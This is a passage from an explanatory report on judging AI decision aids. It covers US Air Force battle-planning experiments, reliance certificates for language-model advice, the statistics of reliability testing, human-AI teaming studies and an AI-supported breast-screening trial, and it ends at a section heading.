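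Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the exercise, gave reporters a more cautious account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gives the example that the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering cloudy weather.

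Claude's remark is compatible with the claim of human-level accuracy, because the human planners may have made mistakes just as often. Henley gives no accuracy figure for them, so the claim is hard to interpret. Even at the same error rate, a tool that produces more options also produces more bad ones. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, a commander would receive 90 bad options per problem, while a human team offering three options would produce about one. People would also need time to review the extra plans. Knowing how good a tool's few top-ranked options are would be more useful than knowing its accuracy across all of them.

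The problems in DASH-3 were harder. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, redirect aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the 97% and 48% figures, along with a statement from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant AI output.

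The human score is probably lower than experienced planners would get in their normal work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their usual training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material, and they forgot some of it. The AI tools received the same material, and an aid that remembers all of it would be useful in a real crisis. But the result is better evidence of how the tools compare with stressed people on unfamiliar problems than with expert staff.

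The 97% is harder to assess. Neither Henley nor Ohlund identifies who judged viability, what standard the judges applied or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. A judge who considered only fuel, timing and routes would favour software that handles those well, while one who asked whether a plan would surprise the enemy might rank the plans differently.

The Air Force also compared the best of several systems with people in general, and picking a winner after the test inflates its score. If seven tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91% by luck alone. Skill and preparation probably mattered too, since Ohlund says the winning company had cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. In a real operation, someone would have to do that work each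 time the data changed.

The third exercise can't show that developers had fixed the weather problem from the second, because the simulation could not fully include weather and organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund also says that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

To judge the results properly, outsiders would need the number of plans scored, every system's result, the scoring rules and how often the judges agreed. Later exercises have not provided this information. After one in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers the July 2026 exercise,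 gives no viability figures. In it, Ohlund says that future scenarios will involve decisions with no perfect answer. That would make the exercises more realistic but also harder to score.

Operators' trust still rose during DASH-3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the system because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. She had no real outcomes to judge the plans by, so her trust rested on her own reading of them and the time they saved. That is a reasonable basis for using the plans as drafts, but an operator who relies on it may miss subtle errors like the one Claude described.

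### Testing how firmly a recommendation holds

A language model's advice raises a further problem, because an operator may ask a question that no test has covered. Vardi and Sedoc propose assessing the support for that one recommendation. Their "reliance certificate" records whether a model keeps the same preference between two options through four kinds of test:

- The model answers the same question ten more times.
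- It answers reworded versions, including ones with the options in reverse order or asking which option is worse.
- It answers for narrower cases. If the question was about managers, this might mean HR managers.
- It answers for broader or related cases, such as all employees.

If the model's preference changes in either of the first two tests, the recommendation gets "No Warrant", meaning the operator has no demonstrated basis for relying on it. If the preference changes only in narrower cases, the recommendation gets "Conditional Warrant", and the operator needs to find out which case applies. If it changes only in broader or related cases, the recommendation gets "Basic Warrant", so it may hold for the original question but not beyond it. A recommendation that passes every test gets "Strong Warrant". With the numbers Vardi and Sedoc used, each certificate takes about 30 extra queries.

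The certificate can reveal weaknesses that aren't apparent from a model's stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence when they compared selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue with selling 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their preference when asked again. When seven models were asked 100 questions, between 25 and 81 of each model's recommendations received No Warrant. The more capable models in each family received fewer.

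Vardi and Sedoc also found that people agreed more on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six, where it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59. A stricter test used a separate set of 40 questions that experts wrote or reviewed. Whenever the experts had a preferred option and the certificate gave any warrant, the model had chosen the experts' option. But the certificate matched the experts' exact category only 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% expected from random assignment.

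The main objection to the certificate is that it misses errors a model makes consistently, as does any check that repeats a question. Agreement among people doesn't rule such errors out, since people can share the mistake. Vardi and Sedoc also acknowledge that a certificate can overstate the support for a recommendation, because the tests cover only some of the relevant variations. They have tested it only on choices between two options, which are far simpler than a battle plan.

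A low result is therefore more informative than a high one. It indicates that the model has no stable preference, perhaps because the options are about equally good. A high result removes one reason for doubt, but the operator still needs evidence from outside the model that the advice is right.

### Judging how well the aid fits the work

Pfaff (2026), who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armies should stop treating reliability as the main test for aids that plan or predict. Pfaff accepts the test for "puzzles", such as identifying an enemy vehicle, because they have right answers. An enemy's intentions are a "mystery", with no answer to check against. A plan's outcome may not show how good the plan was, since the best one available may fail and one based on bad reasoning may succeed.

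He proposes judging whether the staff and their machines together fit the environment they work in. Commanders would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly and without too much effort, whether the explanations it helps people reach are plausible and suited to the situation, and whether feedback leads people to revise their view in time. They would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle and watch for decline.

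This approach has advantages over a repeatability score. An aid that gives the same plan every time doesn't help if the staff can't understand the plan or the enemy has moved. Commanders already judge units by how well the parts work together. The approach also accounts for how a good record can make people less watchful, which Pfaff considers a serious danger of reliable AI.

However, Pfaff offers no data and no scale for measuring fit, so two commanders could watch the same staff and reach opposite conclusions. Plausibility is an especially weak standard for language models, which can write a convincing explanation for a bad plan. A commander might also rate the fit as good because the last operation succeeded, which would again be judging decisions by their outcomes.

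Reliability matters more to planning than the contrast between puzzles and mysteries suggests, because most plans contain many puzzles. A plan to move a brigade overnight assumes a certain fuel use and travel time, an open bridge, and an enemy who stays put until morning. The staff can write down these predictions beforehand and score each one the next day. If the fuel estimates are good and the guesses about the enemy are usually wrong, the staff will know which parts of the next plan to check, even though they will never learn whether a different plan would have worked better.

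## How many cases does it take to show that an aid is reliable?

An aid has to handle about 300 independent cases without failing to show that it fails less than once in 100 cases, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. The number rises if the aid makes a mistake during the test, if the cases resemble one another, or if the institution wants proof that the aid performs better than the people who do the work now. Some serious failures are so rare that no practical test could rule them out, so an institution worried about them needs other evidence too.

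### A clean record

Suppose an aid fails in a share p of cases, and a failure in one case makes a failure in the next no more or less likely. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 299, the chance is just under 5%. An aid that failed 1% of the time or more would rarely produce such a record, so a tester who sees one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

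95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminded surgeons of this kind of rule when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations could still have a true death rate of nearly 6%.

If the aid fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.74 / n. The table shows what this means for an aid that handles 20 cases a day.

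| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, no failures | Time | Cases needed, one failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 3 days | 93 | 5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | 473 | 24 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days | 4,742 | 237 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 4 years | about 47,400 | 6.5 years |

Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards these totals. To show that an aid misses fewer than 1 in 100 sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 300 patients with sepsis. In the Boston hospitals, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, that would take about 9,000 stays, or 15 months at 20 stays a day.

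A test that allows no failures also rejects many good aids. An aid with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 74% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Passing a test of 473 cases that allows one failure is equally strong evidence that the rate is below 1%, and the same aid would pass it 92% of the time. But the testers have to choose the number of cases and allowed failures before they start.

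*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this kind of limit to language models that translate ordinary English into a formal language for describing engineered systems. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 outputs followed the formal language's rules. When software sent the errors back to the model for another try, all 604 eventually did, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.5%. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and only to whether outputs follow the rules, so an output could pass and still describe the wrong system.

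Testers can make an aid look worse than it is by adding up the upper limits on failure rates from separate tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the pessimism in the rule of three. Suppose an aid has three parts, and each gets through 300 tests without a failure. The rule gives each part a 95% limit of 1%, and these add up to 3%. But if the parts' failure rates added up to 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in all 900 tests would be only 5%, so the 95% limit for the whole aid is 1%.

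### Showing that an aid beats people

Institutions often want to know whether an aid makes fewer errors than their staff. Suppose staff are wrong in 10% of cases and the aid in 8%. If each handles a separate group of cases, the number needed is:

cases per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. With error rates of 8% and 10%, each group needs about 3,200 cases. The total of 6,400 would take 320 days at 20 cases a day. If the aid were wrong in 9% of cases instead of 8%, each group would need about 13,500 cases, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

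A silent trial can reduce this number because the aid and the staff judge the same cases. Only cases where one is right and the other wrong help show which is more accurate. If both are wrong in 5% of cases, then only the aid is wrong in 3% and only the staff in 5%. Comparing these disagreements takes about 1,600 cases in total. The saving is smaller if the aid and the staff tend to err on different cases.

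An institution could also settle for showing that the aid is not much worse than its staff, which statisticians call non-inferiority. This can be a sensible standard for an aid that is much cheaper or faster. If the institution would accept an aid up to two percentage points worse, and the true error rates are 8% for the aid and 10% for staff, about 800 cases per group would be enough. But this standard reduces the number of cases needed only if the aid is better than the staff. If both were wrong 10% of the time, the same test would need about 3,500 cases per group.

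Comparisons of rare events are much harder. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. A test would need 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. The calculation also treated the human death rate as fixed and known, which made the task look easier than it is. American deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, so the human rate would probably change during a test that lasted decades.

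### Cases that resemble one another

All these numbers assume independent cases, but forecasts of the same hurricane tend to share their errors. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the average number of cases in a cluster, such as the forecasts for one storm, and r measures the similarity of results within a cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

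In 2025 the National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts for 13 storms, according to Cangialosi and colleagues, so m was about 18.5 forecasts per storm. The values of r in the table are illustrative. The last column gives the approximate upper limit on the rate of some serious error if none of the 240 forecasts had contained one.

| r | Design effect | Equivalent independent forecasts | 95% upper limit with no failures |
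|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 87 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 25 | 11% |
| 1 | 18.5 | 13 | 21% |

More forecasts of the same storms would hardly help. With r at 0.5, forecasting every three hours instead of every six would double the number of forecasts to 480 but raise the equivalent number of independent forecasts only from 24.7 to 25.3. Doubling the number of storms would double that equivalent number.

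Clusters are less obvious in other settings. One patient may set off ten alerts in a night, and one broken data connection can spoil every prediction on a ward. In the Toronto silent trial, the kidney model flagged all 523 kidneys mainly because of a single problem with the image format. The 604 tests of formal-language output may have a similar weakness because they covered four models. If each model received the same 151 requests, the tests provide less evidence than 604 different requests would, and the true upper limit is higher than 0.5%.

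### Failures too rare to find by testing

Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure, 275 million miles, comes from the rule of three. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Two thousand cars could do it in under eight months, but that would put many more people at risk from cars not yet shown to be safe. A self-driving car is not a decision aid, because it acts without a person's approval, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare failure.

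Software that controls an aircraft must meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Developers can't avoid lengthy testing by fixing each bug and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to find the last bug that had to be removed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability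 less. In their example from a military command system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much of a system's future reliability can be predicted from a failure-free record. If an assessor knows nothing else about a system, 1,000 hours without a failure give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion without failing.

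Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft standard would take 1.3 years. Many decision aids could seemingly be tested this way, because they give only a few recommendations a day and a computer can rerun old cases in moments. But the testing would require more than 400 million tests, and someone has to establish the right answer to each. At a minute per answer, that would take nearly 800 years of non-stop work.

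These arguments concern extreme reliability targets that most decision aids don't need to meet. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability usefully, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with it. An institution can realistically test for failures that occur once in 1,000 cases, but at 20 cases a day, testing for failures that occur once in 10,000 takes years.

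### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about an aid before they start, and the rule of three ignores it. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method that adds a limited prior claim, such as "we are 90% confident that this aid fails less than once in 10,000 cases", and assumes the worst about everything the claim leaves open. The worst case is an aid that only just meets that goal if the claim is true and only just misses the required standard if it is false. After n cases without a failure:

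confidence = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the failure rate to rule out, g is the stricter goal in the prior claim, and θ is the assessor's confidence that the aid meets that goal. The table shows how many failure-free cases are needed for 95% confidence that an aid fails less than once in 1,000 cases.

| Prior confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 | Clean cases needed | Days at 20 cases a day |
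|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 42 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 164 |
| 10% | 5,710 | 286 |
| Rule of three, no prior claim | 2,995 | 150 |

The formula comes from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that a self-driving car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor would need 476 million.

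Prior confidence can reduce the amount of evidence needed, but a single failure can cancel that reduction. With 90% prior confidence, 190 million miles without a death would be enough to show a death rate below about 38% of human drivers' rate, but one death would raise the requirement to 3.9 billion miles. This sensitivity is a strength of the method, because a failure should make assessors question the optimistic claim they started with.

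The result is only as good as the prior claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that claim on simple safety features that engineers can verify separately. For a prescribing aid, such a feature might be a short program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. A vendor's own figures are much weaker support, as the first Epic sepsis model's results at Michigan showed. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process is usually enough to justify strong prior beliefs. Even if a process had produced five good systems in five attempts, an assessor with no other information should give the sixth only an 86% chance of being good.

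Even starting points meant to assume nothing about the failure rate can give different estimates. After 300 cases without a failure, one standard "neutral" starting point gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 300, and another gives about 1 in 600. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends using the information people actually have.

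The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and the failure rate is constant. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to let assessors state how confident they are that one failure makes another more likely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the evidence must come from the same version of the software. An update can therefore restart the count.

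Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also show that failure logs that don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Testers should therefore record the type of every failure from the start.

### Near misses and stress tests

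Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If 1 in 50 wrong doses from a prescribing aid would injure a patient, a hospital could show that injuries occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases by showing that wrong doses occur in fewer than 1 in 200. That takes about 600 cases without a wrong dose, instead of 30,000 without an injury.

This assumes that the ratio of near misses to injuries is known and constant. If one wrong dose in ten caused an injury, the same 600 cases would rule out only an injury rate above 1 in 2,000. Developers may also fix common, harmless errors and leave rare, deadly ones in place, so that near misses fall while the danger stays the same. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, useful for planning but unsuitable as proof of safety. With a decision aid, reports of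 near misses will also fall if operators check less.

Testers can also look for failures by choosing rare and difficult cases. Suppose a dangerous combination of two drugs appears in one prescription in 1,000. If testers create 300 such prescriptions and the aid handles them all correctly, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%. Failures involving this combination would then affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all prescriptions. Testers would need about 300,000 ordinary prescriptions to show the same thing.

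The overall score on such a test is misleading until testers adjust it to match the mix of cases in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) includes this adjustment in its method. If an aid is wrong on 1% of 500 ordinary cases and 10% of 500 difficult ones, its raw error rate is 5.5%. But if only 2% of real cases are difficult, its expected error rate in use is about 1.2%.

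The adjustment requires a good estimate of how common each type of case is, and invented cases have to resemble real ones. The most serious limitation is that testers can only create difficulties they have thought of. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software tends to fail on obscure combinations of events rather than under obvious strain, such as the excess load that makes a bridge fail. They therefore regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs, and an assessor learns little about how often the software will fail from seeing it handle I/O-heavy or unusual inputs correctly.

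### Structured assurance arguments

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions behind them. The National Academies recommend a similar approach, with explicit claims about the most important properties and clear assumptions about the environment. A hospital can use an assurance case to combine a silent trial, a proof that a dose limiter works, and evidence that pharmacists check prescriptions, none of which would be enough alone.

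The argument works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose the prescribing aid suggests an overdose in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and the dose limiter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 overdoses. If their failures are independent, an overdose would get through in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. But if both read the patient's weight from the same record and someone has typed it wrongly, they may fail together.

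In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams may make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder for everyone. An assurance case therefore needs evidence that its safeguards fail independently, and someone whose job is to look for reasons the argument might be wrong.

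Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining evidence raises confidence, but they don't expect it to be enough for the most demanding reliability targets. An institution can limit the harm from failures while it gathers more evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe one way to do this, called confidence bootstrapping, in which an organisation releases a self-driving system in stages and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. The method assumes that the early stages are small enough for a failure to be tolerable, and that later conditions resemble earlier ones.

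### Stopping a test early

Testers don't have to fix the number of cases in advance. In sequential testing, they review results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using a rule they wrote down beforehand. This can save a great deal of time, but if testers make up the rule as they go, a poor aid can look good.

Suppose a team wants 299 cases in a row without a failure and starts counting again whenever the aid fails. An aid that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass. On average, this takes about 1,900 cases, or 96 days at 20 a day, and includes about 19 failures. If the team reports only the last 299 cases, readers won't know about those failures. Restarting is reasonable if the developers fixed the aid after each failure, but the team should still report every attempt.

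Repeated testing also makes comparisons between an aid and people less reliable, because each test is another opportunity for a false positive. If an aid and the staff are equally accurate, a team that runs a single test at the 5% significance level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the team instead tests after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly find one about 19% of the time.

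A proper sequential rule accounts for these repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one that compares how well two failure rates fit the results so far. Suppose a hospital wants to accept an aid that fails in 0.5% of cases and reject one that fails in 2%, with roughly a 5% risk of each mistake. Under Wald's rule, it can accept the aid after 194 cases without a failure. Each failure adds about 92 cases to that total, and the hospital rejects the aid if a third failure occurs within the first 82 cases. An aid with a true failure rate of 0.5% would need about 320 cases on average, while a fixed-length test with the same risks would need more than 500.

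A test that allowed no failures could rule out a 2% failure rate after 149 clean cases, whereas Wald's rule requires 194. But under Wald's rule, a good aid can still pass after one unlucky failure.

The number of failures may also matter less than whether new kinds keep appearing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to decide when a system is ready for release, based on the chance of a failure that existing safeguards would not address. A simple estimate of this chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests reveal three such types, the next case has about a 0.3% chance of revealing a new type. The approach suits language models, which can fail in many ways, but it needs a consistent way to decide whether two failures are of the same type.

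### How much proof is enough

The number of cases should depend on how much harm an error does. An institution can work backwards from the harm it would accept:

acceptable failure rate = acceptable harms per year / (cases per year × share of failures that cause harm)

Suppose a hospital's aid recommends 20 doses a day, or 7,300 a year, and managers would accept at most one serious injury every ten years. If one wrong dose in ten would seriously injure a patient, the aid can be wrong no more than once in 7,300 doses. Showing that would take nearly 22,000 cases without an error, or three years. If a pharmacist checked the doses, so that only one wrong dose in 100 caused a serious injury, the limit would be 1 in 730, and the test would take about 2,200 cases, or less than four months. But the hospital would have to make sure the pharmacist kept checking as the aid's record grew. An office that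 uses an aid to draft routine emails might accept one bad draft in 20, which it could test in three days.

Some industries already link evidence to harm in this way. Salako and Muhammad describe the car industry's ISO 26262 standard, which rates each hazard by its severity, how often people face it and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be.

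How well the present method performs also matters. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Suppose staff are wrong in 10% of cases, an aid is wrong in 5%, and their errors are equally harmful. At 20 cases a day, nine days of testing would provide 180 cases, which is usually about enough to show that the aid's error rate is below 10%. Each further day of testing leads to one avoidable error on average. A hospital that demanded fewer than one error in 1,000 would reject this aid and keep a method that is wrong twice as often.

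## Does a reliable aid lead its users to better decisions?

People usually decide better with a reliable aid than without one. In experiments, though, a person and an aid together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. Results from actual workplaces are mixed. An AI aid helped Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers with less reading, while one in Kenyan clinics improved clinicians' decisions without a clear benefit to patients.

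### How a person and an aid can score below or above the aid

Suppose an operator answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an aid does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both will be right in 72 and both wrong in two. They will disagree in the other 26, where the aid is right in 18 and the operator in eight. The pair will get 90 answers right if the operator always follows the aid, 98 if the operator settles every disagreement correctly, and about 85 if the operator settles each disagreement by tossing a coin.

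Each time the operator overrules the aid, the pair gains a right answer if the aid was wrong and loses one if it was right. The pair therefore beats the aid only if more than half of the operator's overrides are correct. An operator who overruled at random would be correct in 31% of disagreements (8 of 26), so beating the aid takes skill at spotting its mistakes.

The possible gain also depends on whether the operator and the aid make different mistakes. If both were wrong in the same eight cases instead of two, the pair would get only 92 right even with perfect choices.

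### Scoring reliance case by case

The table shows how four imaginary operators might handle the 26 disagreements.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 18) | Wrong advice rejected (of 8) | Times the operator sided with the aid (of 26) | Right answers in all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 18 | 0 | 26 | 90 |
| Never follows the aid | 0 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Good at spotting its errors | 16 | 6 | 18 | 94 |
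| Poor at spotting its errors | 11 | 1 | 18 | 84 |

The last two operators each give the same final answer as the aid 92% of the time, counting the cases where they agreed with it from the start. A manager who saw only that acceptance rate could not tell that one operator gets four more answers in 100 right than the aid does, while the other gets six fewer.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that separate these operators:

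relative AI reliance = right advice accepted / cases where the operator was first wrong and the aid was right

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / cases where the operator was first right and the aid was wrong

The operator who is good at spotting errors scores 89% on the first measure and 75% on the second, while the poor one scores 61% and 13%. Both measures exclude cases where the operator and the aid agreed from the start. An older approach counts every right answer that matches the aid's as appropriate reliance. By that standard, the poor operator followed 83 of the aid's 90 right answers, but had already reached the same answer in 72 of those 83 cases.

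These measures are hard to use in real work because they require the operator to answer before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected that initial answer, but a nurse who receives an alert has usually not written down a judgement first. Relative self-reliance is also calculated from few cases when the aid is usually right. In the example, 100 cases provide only eight chances to reject wrong advice, and an aid that was right 99% of the time would provide fewer than one. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about how professionals behave.

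### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The two sets have almost no studies in common.

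Both reviews report Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the pair did better than whatever it was compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Review and comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
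| 2024: pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| 2026: pair against the person alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| 2026: pair against the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

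Most decision aids help people choose between set options, and the 2024 review found a loss on tasks of that kind. Its finding for creating content is less certain, because it rests on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero.

The largest contrast in the 2024 review was between tasks where the AI was stronger and tasks where the person was. One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This explanation fits both results, but it remains a hypothesis because the tasks also differed in other ways.

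If this is right, it is a problem for anyone buying an aid. An institution has the most to gain from an aid that outperforms its staff, but staff seem worst at judging which advice to reject when the aid is better than they are.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most experiments in the 2024 review used fairly simple systems that predate today's language models, and that the results varied enormously. The 2026 review found a loss with generative AI too, which largely answers the point about older systems. The variation remains, so neither review's average can predict how well a particular aid will work in a particular hospital or office.

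The 2026 review has its own weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. The other experiments could show that AI helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments, a smaller loss remained (−0.20 instead of −0.35).

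In the 2026 review, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In most of the older experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then accepted or changed it. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that reviewing every answer an aid gives may be a poor use of people's skill.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested an AI aid for reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms so that about 90% were each read by one radiologist and the rest by two, and it also helped the radiologists look for cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

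Researchers can't tell straight away how many cancers a screening method misses, so in this trial they counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this count, the trial's main result. The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

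| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

The aid roughly halved the amount of mammogram reading without more missed cancers or more false alarms. The trial showed that AI-supported reading led to no more than 20% more interval cancers, as it aimed to. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

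The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. Applying the trial's rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 339 cancers found at screening with AI and 264 without it, and 82 and 93 interval cancers. Radiologists with the aid therefore found about 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones that the next screening would have found at a later stage. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial measured neither deaths nor this overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

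The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It does show whether the new arrangement beats the present one, which is the question a screening programme faces. Larger but non-randomised comparisons gave similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in a German study of 463,094 women was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after it introduced AI.

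### Primary care in Kenya

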